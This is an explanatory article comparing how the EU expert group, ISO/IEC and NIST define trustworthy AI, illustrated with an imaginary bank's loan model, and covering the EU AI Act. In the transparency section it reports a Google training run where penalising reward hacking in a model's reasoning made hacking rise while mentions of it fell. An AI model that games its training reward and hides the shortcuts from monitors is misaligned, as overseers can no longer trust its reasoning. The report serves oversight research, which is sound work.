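# Trustworthiness characteristics: how standards bodies define trustworthy AI

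## What "trustworthy" means in AI standards, and where the lists came from

Trustworthiness characteristics are the properties that a standards document lists as making an AI system trustworthy, such as reliability, safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness. Three of these lists are the best known. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (the EU expert group) presented seven requirements in April 2019. In May 2020 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TR 24028, a survey of the subject. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed seven characteristics in its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (the NIST framework).

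### Standards, frameworks and laws

A standards body is an organisation in which specialists agree on technical definitions, requirements and test methods. According to the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (TR 24028, 2020), member national bodies take part in technical committees, one of which deals with AI. The resulting standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. A technical report (TR) gathers information and contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail. TR 24028 surveys threats to AI systems and ways of reducing them, but it does not cover levels of trustworthiness, so a company cannot use it to show that a system is trustworthy enough.

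NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, wrote its framework for voluntary use. In a draft, it warned readers against treating the text as a checklist or using it to certify an AI system. In a section of the U.S. Code, Congress ordered NIST to develop "a voluntary risk management framework." That order binds NIST, but no company has to use the framework. The EU expert group had no power to make law either. Its guidelines were advice, though European and American lawmakers have since drawn on such lists.

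### The ISO definition

ISO and IEC define trustworthiness in TR 24028 as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the report unchanged as *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

"Stakeholders" are any people, groups or organisations that can affect a decision or activity, can be affected by it, or believe they are affected. For AI, ISO and IEC include the people who supply training data, developers, users, testing agencies and broader society. They add that some stakeholders may not know the system exists. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the definition, because people can hardly have expectations of a system they have never heard of. A passer-by whose face a camera compares with a watch list is a stakeholder, for example, but somebody else has to supply her expectations.

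ISO and IEC accept that stakeholders will rank the characteristics differently. They conclude that a speaker should specify who trusts whom, and in which aspects of the system's development and use, rather than speak only of "trustworthy AI" in general.

Because the definition includes the word "verifiable", a system that meets everyone's expectations does not qualify as trustworthy if its maker cannot show that it meets them. The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements. ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), a general vocabulary for information technology, keeps the same definition of trustworthiness and explains that verifiability includes both measurability and demonstration by objective evidence.

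The demand also means that someone must first turn an expectation into a requirement precise enough to check. For example, a loan applicant expects fair treatment, which an engineer might write down as a maximum gap in approval rates between equally creditworthy men and women. That choice determines much of what counts as fair, and the definition doesn't specify who makes it.

ISO and IEC distinguish trustworthiness from trust, which is the degree of confidence that a user or other stakeholder has that a product will behave as intended. Trust is thus a state of the person, while trustworthiness is a property of the product, and either can exist without the other.

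TR 24028 also places trustworthiness within "quality of use", as a non-functional requirement, which concerns how well a system works rather than which tasks it performs. Its twelve examples of trustworthiness characteristics are safety, security, privacy, reliability, resilience, availability, integrity, authenticity, transparency, accountability, usability and quality. TS 5723 includes all twelve and adds accuracy, robustness and controllability. Neither document lists fairness as an example, although TR 24028 states elsewhere that the trustworthiness of machine-learning systems implies an absence of inappropriate bias.

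### The three lists side by side

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out the seven European requirements under a broader statement that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. A draft published in December 2018 received more than 500 comments, and a self-assessment checklist based on the requirements followed in July 2020. The seven American characteristics appear in the summary of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). TR 24028 has no single numbered list, so the middle column below combines the examples in its definition with the properties in its scope and its chapter on mitigation.

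| Subject | EU expert group (2019) | ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) | NIST framework (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | Technical robustness and safety | Reliability, accuracy, robustness, availability | Valid and reliable |
| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Safety | Safe |
| Security | Technical robustness and safety | Security, resilience, integrity, authenticity | Secure and resilient |
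| Openness about the system | Transparency | Transparency | Accountable and transparent |
| Reasons for an output | Transparency | Explainability | Explainable and interpretable |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Personal data | Privacy and data governance | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced |
| Fair treatment | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Reduction of bias | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
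| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Controllability | Not listed |
| Effects on society and nature | Societal and environmental well-being | Not listed (an annex covers societal issues) | Not listed |
| General product quality | Not listed | Quality, usability | Not listed |

The lists share core characteristics but differ on less central ones. Only the EU expert group made societal and environmental well-being a requirement, and it said AI should benefit future generations too. Only ISO and IEC listed quality and usability as separate characteristics.

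Human oversight has no exact ISO equivalent. Under the European requirement, AI should help people make informed decisions, and a person should be able to supervise the system, either within each decision or at a higher level. The nearest ISO term is controllability, which ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines as a property that lets "a human or another external agent" intervene in a system's functioning. A program supervised only by another program could therefore meet the ISO definition but not the European requirement.

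Neither item is among NIST's seven characteristics. The framework's summary does name human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability, but as core concepts of "responsible AI", which concerns how organisations should behave. That may be why they are missing from the list, which describes what systems should be like. The drafting history suggests that this distinction was hard to maintain.

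### How NIST arrived at seven characteristics

The framework began with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which gave NIST two years from 1 January 2021 to develop it. Congress told the agency to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness and named twelve: fairness, bias, ethics, safety, security, privacy, robustness, transparency, explainability, interpretability, validation and verification. It also allowed for other properties common to all sectors, and asked NIST to align the framework with international standards as appropriate. NIST added accountability and reliability, but never included ethics as an item on any of its lists.

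In late July 2021, NIST asked the public for information. The request, as quoted in Route Fifty's *NIST seeks input on AI risk management framework* (2021), listed eight characteristics: accuracy, reliability, robustness, safety, privacy, security (resilience), explainability and interpretability (counted as one), and mitigation of harmful bias. The list omitted transparency, which Congress had named, and did not use the word "fairness".

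A discussion paper that October, NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), brought them back by sorting everything into three classes. The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dated 17 March, kept the classes and their twelve items:

- Technical characteristics were accuracy, reliability, robustness, and resilience or security. Designers control these directly and can measure them with standard tests, many of which a computer can run unaided.
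- Socio-technical characteristics were explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias. These depend on how people use and perceive a system, and NIST held that no automated process could yet measure them.
- Guiding principles were fairness, accountability and transparency, which NIST treated as social values that vary between cultures.

NIST put safety in the middle class in its October paper, reasoning that experts declare a drug or medical device safe relative to the state of the art and to what society expects. The finding is therefore a human judgement, even where the evidence is numerical.

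NIST did not categorise the characteristics consistently. The opening pages of its October paper described transparency as a matter of perception and privacy as a guiding value, but the itemised lists a few pages later classed transparency as a guiding principle and privacy as a socio-technical attribute. In the March draft, the overview gave the principles as accountability, fairness and equity, but the main text replaced equity with transparency.

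In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, six researchers at the University of California, Berkeley (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) pointed out this last mismatch and also criticised the classes themselves. They argued that all three classes were socio-technical, because a person has to choose the metric and the threshold in each. For example, someone has to judge whether 95 per cent accuracy is enough for reading X-rays. The researchers also asked why NIST had chosen those three principles and left out human oversight and societal well-being, both of which NIST had noted in the European guidelines.

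The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (18 August 2022) dropped the classes. It merged accuracy and robustness into "valid and reliable", bias with fairness, transparency with accountability, and explainability with interpretability, reducing the list from twelve items to seven. The final text of January 2023 kept the same seven but moved fairness from third place to last. In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), five of the Berkeley researchers welcomed the change, called the old split confusing, and commended NIST for confirming that every characteristic involves human judgement.

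NIST did not add the missing principles. In October 2021, it had matched both human oversight and well-being to its own guiding principles. When it compared its terms with the European ones again in August 2022, it placed human oversight under "transparent and accountable" and left well-being out.

Merging the characteristics into a single list of seven adjectives also lost information, a loss the Berkeley letter does not mention. The March draft roughly separated the items readers could test from those they would have to argue about, and that distinction was useful under a definition of trustworthiness that depends on verification. The researchers were right that people choose every threshold, but once someone has chosen one, a computer can check an accuracy rate against it. No comparable check exists for whether an organisation is answerable for harm.

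### Whether a machine can be trustworthy at all

The single list also turned social values into attributes of machines. In March 2022 accountability was the principle that operators and their organisations should answer for outcomes, but by August "accountable" described the AI itself. In margin notes on the NIST draft, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade objected that a system cannot take blame or a penalty, so the accountable party is whoever built or deployed it. He made a similar objection about privacy and bias, which he regarded as human constructs that AI systems can affect.

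Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the 52 members of the EU expert group, had already made the strongest form of this objection. In April 2019, as the Commission presented the guidelines, he published a commentary, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He thought the guidelines were a compromise to be less than proud of, but also the best text on the subject in the world. Still, he called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", writing that "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy".

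Philosophers have a longer version of this argument, in which trust involves a human quality that technologies lack, so calling AI "trustworthy" is a category mistake. The argument depends largely on what trust is. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of work by the ethicist Mark Ryan, distinguishes a rational account of trust from affective and normative ones. On the rational account, trust is a calculated bet on future behaviour, and the trusted party's motives do not matter. Ryan grants that AI could be trustworthy in that sense, but doubts that this is what people usually mean by the word. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) focuses on the practical worry that people who keep using the phrase may shift responsibility from those who can bear it to machines that cannot.

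The standards bodies could reply that they use the word in a defined engineering sense. Their definition requires an ability and evidence of it, but not goodwill, good motives or good character. ISO and IEC also apply the term to organisations, and to data and services, which have no motives. They define "accountability" in an engineering sense too: a system is accountable if each action can be traced to whoever or whatever performed it. They distinguish this from the obligation of a person or organisation to answer for its conduct. On this reading, Metzinger's sentence is true of the everyday word but does not apply to the technical term.

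That reply is sound but limited, because the standards bodies do not always keep to the technical sense. In the August 2022 draft, NIST called trustworthiness "a social concept" that is greater than the sum of its parts. In the final framework, it expects that managing risk will enhance trustworthiness and "in turn, cultivate public trust". But the public does not read the definitions and will take the term in its everyday sense. Since the term was chosen partly for its effect on the public, the technical definition does not fully answer the worry about misplaced responsibility.

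Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology regulation at Oxford, argue that the EU's AI Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk, so that a system counts as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable. A regulator can find a risk acceptable while the people exposed to it have good reason not to trust the system, for instance because they do not trust the authority that runs it. As written, the ISO definition is broader, since it starts from stakeholders' expectations. But ISO and IEC define safety, one of its characteristics, as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", so somebody still has to decide what is tolerable, and it is often not the person who bears the risk.

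## The seven NIST characteristics, defined and told apart

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, defines the seven characteristics and takes several of the definitions from ISO. NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, so the wording may change. Many of the terms overlap in ordinary speech, and the easiest way to tell two of them apart is to find a system that has one property but not the other.

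The examples in this section involve an imaginary bank that uses a model to screen loan applications. The model uses an applicant's income, debts, employment and repayment record to estimate the chance that she will fall behind on payments within two years. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance is above 10 per cent.

### Valid and reliable

NIST defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It does not define validity itself. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions.

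Suppose the bank trained its model on its loan officers' past decisions, because it had thirty years of decisions but only patchy repayment records. The model matches the officers' decisions 97% of the time, month after month, and never crashes. It is reliable by the engineers' specification. But the bank wants to know who will repay, and the officers may have been poor judges of that, so nobody has validated the model for its intended use. Reliability is measured against a written requirement, so a reliable system can be useless if that requirement is wrong.

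To show validity, the bank would have to compare the model's predictions with actual repayments on loans left out of the training data. Evidence of reliability takes longer to gather, because NIST means correct operation over a system's entire lifetime. Organisations often collect it by continuing to test or monitor a system after launch.

NIST discusses accuracy and robustness under the same heading. Accuracy is how close results are to the true values, or to values accepted as true. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance in varied circumstances. A loan model trained in years of low unemployment might judge this year's applicants well, then misjudge thousands when a recession arrives or when the bank starts lending to freelance drivers. That model was accurate but not robust, though it may have been reliable, because reliability concerns performance under stated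 conditions and these conditions are new. NIST also expects a robust system to limit harm to people in unexpected settings. The loan model could do so by passing unfamiliar kinds of applications to a loan officer.

For accuracy, NIST wants false positive and false negative rates, measured on realistic test sets that represent the expected use, and details of the test method. A lender, for example, can count the approved borrowers who default, but it never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid. Unless it approves some applicants it would normally refuse, it largely has to guess one of the two error rates.

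### Safe

NIST takes its definition of safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723. Under that definition, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, put people's lives or health, property or the environment in danger.

The phrase "under defined conditions" limits the claim a good deal. The bank might define the conditions as personal loans of up to £20,000, to adults living in one country, with an officer checking every approval that would take more than a third of the borrower's income. Within those limits, it can gather evidence that the model does not push people into debts that cost them their homes. If a manager then uses the same model for mortgages, the finding of safety no longer applies, although nothing in the model has changed. Whoever writes the conditions decides much of what "safe" amounts to, and a developer could earn the label by writing them narrowly. (Whether the definition reaches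 catastrophic harm is a separate dispute.)

Safety is different from reliability, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the loan model crashes most afternoons, and each time the software sends the waiting applications to loan officers, who decide them by hand. The model is unreliable, but nobody is harmed. It is worse when a model is reliable but unsafe. If its specification is to maximise interest income, it can meet that specification every day while approving loans that borrowers cannot afford.

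NIST's practical approaches to safety include rigorous simulation, testing in the field of use, live monitoring, and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour. NIST also calls for documentation of risks based on real incidents. It gives the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death, so a system that doses drugs would rank well above a loan model.

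### Secure and resilient

NIST calls a system secure if it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that keep out unauthorised users. The common threats are adversarial examples (inputs crafted to fool a model), data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and theft of the model or its training data. A resilient system can withstand an unexpected adverse event and return to normal, or at least degrade safely.

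A bank's loan model can be resilient to events that involve no attacker, such as a flood at the data centre, and still be insecure. If a backup site takes over within the hour, the model is resilient, but a fraud ring could still submit hundreds of invented applications, watch which ones succeed, and learn what job and income to claim. Another bank might block the fraud ring but take three weeks to recover from a flood.

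NIST does not fully separate security from resilience. It calls them "related but distinct" but also says that security includes resilience, which would make the second bank insecure too. A workable reading is that security concerns an adversary, while resilience also covers accidents.

The chapter sets no tests of its own for either property and refers readers to NIST's cybersecurity guidance. A bank could hire people to attack its model and hold recovery drills. The vocabulary of attacks is still in progress. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy and glossary that concentrates on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. ("Super intelligence" is the agency's term for AI in the draft.)

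### Transparent, explainable and interpretable

NIST pairs transparency with accountability, and explainability with interpretability. It distinguishes three of the four by what they can show: what happened in the system (transparency), how the system reached a decision (explainability), and why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user (interpretability).

Suppose the bank refuses a self-employed plumber. To be transparent, it tells her that a model scored her application, which records the model used, and that the score led to the refusal. An explanation describes how the model produced the score: it combined forty inputs through several hundred small decision trees, and her uneven income raised the estimated risk more than any other input. An interpretation tells her that her outgoings exceeded her income in four of the past twelve months, and that borrowers in that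 position often miss payments. She can use that information, and might respond by showing a signed contract for next year.

The bank could achieve any one of these without achieving all three. It could publish its training data, its code and every number inside a large neural network, and still be unable to trace how the network turned her figures into a refusal. An engineer could draw an exact chart of each input's contribution that a plumber couldn't understand. A clerk could correctly tell her that one in six applicants with her score misses payments, even if nobody at the bank knows how the model arrives at a score.

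The evidence for each characteristic differs accordingly. A bank can show transparency with its notices to applicants, records of where the training data came from, and a log of who made which design decisions. An explanation is useful if engineers can use it to find faults in the system, since NIST expects explainable systems to be easier to debug and monitor. An interpretation works if the applicant understands it.

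NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. It warns that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, although an opaque one is harder to judge. The definition concerns the availability of information, and plentiful information can still be a poor guide to what a system does.

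A case from Google illustrates the difficulty. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut that scores well in training without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

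During training, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

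Disclosure can therefore look better while conduct gets worse. It could also look worse with no change in conduct, if a model's explanations began to include shortcuts the model had been taking all along. The bank would make the same mistake if its managers penalised every refusal letter that gave an applicant's postcode as a reason. The postcode would soon disappear from the letters, but the model might go on using it.

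### Accountable

NIST does not quite define accountability in the chapter. It says that trustworthy AI depends on accountability, that accountability presupposes transparency, and that anyone seeking accountability should consider the roles of the people who build and deploy a system. A reasonable working definition is that an identifiable person or organisation answers for the outcome and can put it right.

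A bank can be transparent without being accountable. Suppose it publishes a full description of its model, and the plumber uses that description to prove that the model confused her repayment record with her sister's. The bank blames the company that sold it the model, the company blames the credit bureau that supplied the record, and the bureau says it didn't refuse her the loan. She knows why she was refused, but none of the three accepts responsibility.

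Accountability without transparency is harder to illustrate, and it should be impossible if, as NIST says, accountability "presupposes" transparency. A bank that revealed nothing about its model but compensated every wrongly refused applicant would seem at least partly accountable. But an applicant would first have to find out that her refusal was wrong, which may be what NIST means.

Most of the evidence for accountability comes from the organisation rather than the software. A bank could show that a named officer is responsible for the model, that applicants can appeal, and that some appeals succeed. NIST suggests that developers and deployers adjust these practices in proportion to the stakes, particularly where life or liberty is at risk.

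### Privacy-enhanced

NIST describes privacy as the norms and practices that help safeguard people's autonomy, identity and dignity. These norms and practices typically concern freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's control over what others learn about them.

Privacy is easy to confuse with security because both can involve keeping data away from people who should not have it, but a system can have one without the other. A bank that asks an applicant for six facts, with her consent, and deletes them after the decision respects her privacy, but its system is still insecure if an intruder can guess the administrator's password and change the scores. Another bank might encrypt everything and keep every outsider away, yet invade her privacy by inferring from her card payments at a pharmacy that she is pregnant. NIST warns about such inferences, in which an AI system identifies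 individuals or works out previously private facts about them.

As evidence, a bank can document how little data it collects and how it strips out names or combines records, all practices NIST recommends. It can also ask testers to try to recover facts about real applicants from the model's outputs.

### Fair, with harmful bias managed

Fairness, for NIST, includes concerns for equality and equity, which organisations pursue by addressing harmful bias and discrimination. NIST sets no single standard of fairness, but it does sort bias into three categories, and any of them can arise without prejudice or discriminatory intent:

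- Systemic bias comes from institutions and society. If banks avoided certain neighbourhoods for decades, people there have thin credit histories, and a model trained on credit histories will mark them down.
- Computational and statistical bias often stems from samples that do not represent the population. With only a few hundred recent immigrants in its training data, the loan model will probably make more mistakes about immigrants.
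- Human-cognitive bias concerns how people use a system's output or fill in missing information. A loan officer might treat a borderline score as a verdict, or assume the worst about an applicant who left a box blank.

A bank can find the second kind by breaking down the model's error rates by group, though it must then choose among fairness measures that can conflict. The other two are harder to detect from the model's figures, so an auditor would need to look at the history behind the data and watch loan officers at work.

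The name of the characteristic joins fairness to the management of bias, but NIST says that a system can manage bias without being fair. For example, a bank could balance its loan model's predictions across men and women and across ethnic groups, but accept applications only through a phone app that blind applicants cannot use.

### How researchers use the same words

These distinctions are more useful to a regulator or a buyer if the people who build AI draw them too. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, by Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looks at how researchers use the terms. Its title refers to a character in *The Princess Bride* who doubts that another character understands a word he keeps using.

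The researchers took 13 keywords from the NIST framework, leaving out "valid" and "accurate" because the terms are too general in AI research, and adding "trust". They used a classifier to identify 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021 in a merged collection of six databases. An English-only search of titles and abstracts found at least one keyword in 322,209 of them, or 14 per cent. Because counting words doesn't show how an author meant them, the researchers also reviewed the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all.

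Papers usually used most of the keywords in roughly NIST's sense. The exceptions were often about making something other than AI safe or reliable. About half of the safety papers applied AI to improve safety in fields such as construction or medicine, and about a third of the reliability papers likewise focused on the reliability of other things, including one on a tunnel-boring machine. Some researchers treated explainability and interpretability as synonyms. Probasco and colleagues also noticed that Amazon defines those two terms in nearly the reverse of how NIST does, so a bank that buys an "interpretable" model should ask what the seller means.

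"Bias" had two different meanings in the 50 abstracts. In nearly two-thirds of them, it was a technical term. "Inductive bias" is the set of assumptions that lets a model generalise beyond its examples, and the "biases" in "weights and biases" are numbers that a neural network adds during its calculations. The remaining third dealt with racial or gender bias, or with ways of reducing bias. The loan model needs bias in the technical sense, because it could not score a new applicant without some assumption about how income relates to repayment. Counting every use of "bias" in these highly cited papers as research on discrimination would overestimate that research about threefold. In their summary, the researchers describe the field as "evenly split" between the two meanings, which does not match their own count.

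*Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024), a later version for the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, compared the same research papers with ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Accountability was one of the most frequent terms in the policy documents but the rarest in the research. In 2021 it appeared in 276 papers, while reliability appeared in 14,812.

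Part of the gap probably comes from reliability, which authors can claim for almost any method in a single phrase. The rest may arise because accountability depends largely on institutional arrangements that computer scientists can't build. In the policy documents, it is mainly a matter of who can stop a system, who can challenge its decisions and who answers for them. Canada, for example, holds the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme responsible for the automated system it uses. Privacy researchers, by contrast, have techniques to improve, such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the highly cited accountability papers discussed the concept or its importance and did not propose a way to achieve it in a given case.

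Both studies cover papers only through 2021, more than a year before NIST published its final definitions, so the agreement they found cannot have come from researchers adopting the framework. Interest in accountability was already growing by then. Of 11 leading AI conferences, none mentioned it in a call for papers in 2019, five did in 2021, and six did in 2023.

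## How the characteristics are weighed against each other and used in law

NIST does not give its seven characteristics equal standing. It calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness and puts them at the base of its diagram. If the imaginary bank's loan model can't predict who will repay, good security and privacy won't make it worth using. Accountability and transparency run down the side of the diagram because they relate to all the others.

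NIST sets no pass mark for any characteristic and no weights for comparing them. It leaves the metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement. The seven characteristics rarely all apply in one setting, according to NIST, so someone has to decide which ones matter before weighing them. For example, software that predicts when a wind turbine's bearings will fail may handle no personal data, in which case privacy hardly matters.

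Improving one characteristic can also worsen another. NIST mentions a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The bank could replace its several hundred decision trees with a ten-question points table that a refused applicant would understand, but the table might predict repayment less well. NIST also warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. If the bank adds random noise to its records so that nobody can identify an individual, the noise will distort the patterns in the records of a few hundred recent immigrants much more than those in the records of many thousands of other customers. The model would then make more mistakes about immigrants, which would make it less fair.

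According to NIST, analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot determine how to resolve it. NIST asks organisations to resolve trade-offs in a transparent and justifiable way, so two banks could resolve the same conflict in opposite ways and both follow the framework.

### The weakest characteristic or the best balance

NIST says that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests judging a system by its lowest score. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that trustworthy AI requires balancing the characteristics, which suggests that strength in one can make up for some weakness in another.

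Ranking systems by their lowest score can give a different result from ranking them by their average. In an invented example, an auditor scores two systems from 0 to 1 on each of seven characteristics. System A scores 0.9 on six of them and 0.3 on privacy, while system B scores 0.7 on all seven. System B has the higher minimum (0.7 against 0.3), but system A has the higher average (0.81 against 0.70). A weighted average would put B ahead only if privacy carried more than a third of the total weight.

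Neither rule works well alone. Under the minimum, A's developer could let the other six scores fall from 0.9 to 0.3 without affecting the result. Under the average, a system that leaks its customers' medical histories could still rate well if its other scores were high.

The most sensible way to keep both statements is to set a minimum score for each characteristic and balance the characteristics only in systems that meet every minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, A fails and B ranks first, but if it is 0.25, both pass and A ranks first because its average is higher. The ranking therefore depends on the minimums, which NIST does not provide.

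The example also treats 0.7 for privacy as equal to 0.7 for safety, although there is no common scale for the two. NIST's August 2022 draft described trustworthiness as greater than the sum of its parts, but five months later NIST described it as only as strong as its weakest part.

### A fairness conflict that better engineering rarely removes

Conflicts can also arise within a single characteristic. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, X and Y. In group X, 50 per cent of applicants would default if they got a loan, compared with 20 per cent in group Y. In both groups, the model catches 80 per cent of the people who would default, and 80 per cent of its refusals are correct. (A real lender could only estimate some of these figures.)

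| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters refused | 400 | 160 |
| Good payers refused | 100 | 40 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of good payers refused | 20% | 5% |

The bank is right that a refusal means the same thing in both groups, but a good payer in group X is still four times as likely to be refused as one in group Y.

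Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined this problem in the criminal courts, where some judges see a score for the chance that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had cited unequal error rates as evidence that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased against black defendants. Chouldechova showed that these differences follow directly from using a tool that is free of predictive bias on groups that reoffend at different rates. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. The longer version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the relation as a formula:

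$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

For the bank, *FPR* (the false positive rate) is the share of good payers it refuses, and *p* is the share of the group who would default. *PPV* (positive predictive value) is the share of refusals that are correct, and *FNR* (the false negative rate) is the share of defaulters the model misses. The second and third factors are 0.25 and 0.8 for both groups. The first is 1 for group X, which has as many defaulters as good payers, and 0.25 for group Y. Multiplying the three factors gives an *FPR* of 20 per cent for group X and 5 per cent for group Y.

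If the default rates differ, the bank cannot equalise all three of the other quantities unless the model never refuses a good payer or never catches a defaulter. It still has a choice about which inequality to accept:

- It can leave the model alone and accept that good payers in group X face four times the risk of a wrongful refusal.
- It can cut wrongful refusals in group X to 5 per cent while keeping refusals 80 per cent correct. The formula then allows it to catch only 20 per cent of that group's defaulters. The bank could do this by enforcing a random quarter of the model's refusals in group X. That would spare 75 good payers, but it would also approve 300 more people who go on to default, which hurts the borrowers as well as the bank.
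- It can raise wrongful refusals in group Y to 20 per cent while still catching 80 per cent of defaulters. That means refusing 160 good payers there instead of 40, and only half the refusals would be correct. Nobody in group X gains anything.

The bank could also change what happens after a high-risk score. Chouldechova notes that the impact of an unbiased tool depends on how and where people use it. If the score led to a meeting with a loan officer, someone who would repay might lose an afternoon but still get the loan.

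The formula takes the default rates as given. It cannot show whether group X defaults more often because earlier lenders charged its members higher interest, or whether the bank should do something about that. NIST asks the bank to manage harmful bias but does not say which of these options does so best.

### What the EU AI Act settles

The bank's choice becomes a legal question once lawmakers adopt the characteristics. The preamble to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, cites the seven requirements that the EU expert group published in 2019. It describes them as non-binding principles that should inform voluntary codes of conduct.

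The Act's binding requirements apply mainly to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) lists these requirements by article. A provider (a company that develops a system or markets it under its own name) must manage risks, govern its data, and keep technical documentation and logs. It must also give information to deployers (the organisations that use the system), allow for human oversight, and achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

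Much of the 2019 list therefore became law. The Act devotes an article to human oversight, which NIST left off its list. Societal and environmental well-being did not become a requirement for high-risk systems. Fairness appears chiefly as a duty concerning data. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this duty as requiring providers to have ways to detect, prevent and correct biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The Act doesn't specify which error rates a lender should equalise.

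Lawmakers did settle one conflict between privacy and fairness. The bank needs data on its applicants' ethnicity to check whether its model treats ethnic groups alike, but EU law protects such data especially strictly. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process it in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, so a bank that buys its model can now run the check itself.

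The bank may use these data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Fairness takes priority over privacy only where the bias check is strictly necessary, and privacy still limits how the bank carries it out. NIST gives no comparable rule for any pair of characteristics.

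### Late standards and later dates

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write. A product that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to conform to the matching EU rules, but only once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for citation.

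The first such standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A company that wants to rely on it should first check whether the Commission has cited it. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come.

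EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work. It could help the bank's supplier keep an orderly record of how it chose an error rate, but a management standard is not meant to determine the right rate. If a later standard specified a fairness measure, a technical committee would in effect be making that choice for the bank.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows committees to speed up AI standards by skipping the formal vote if the consultation on a draft has a positive outcome. Comments from the consultation then go into the next version, so an objection to a threshold could remain unanswered while companies were already using the first version to show compliance. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

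The law's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The European Parliament and Council cited the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

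In December 2026, lenders do not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Some may not have to in 2028 either, because a model put into service before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly.

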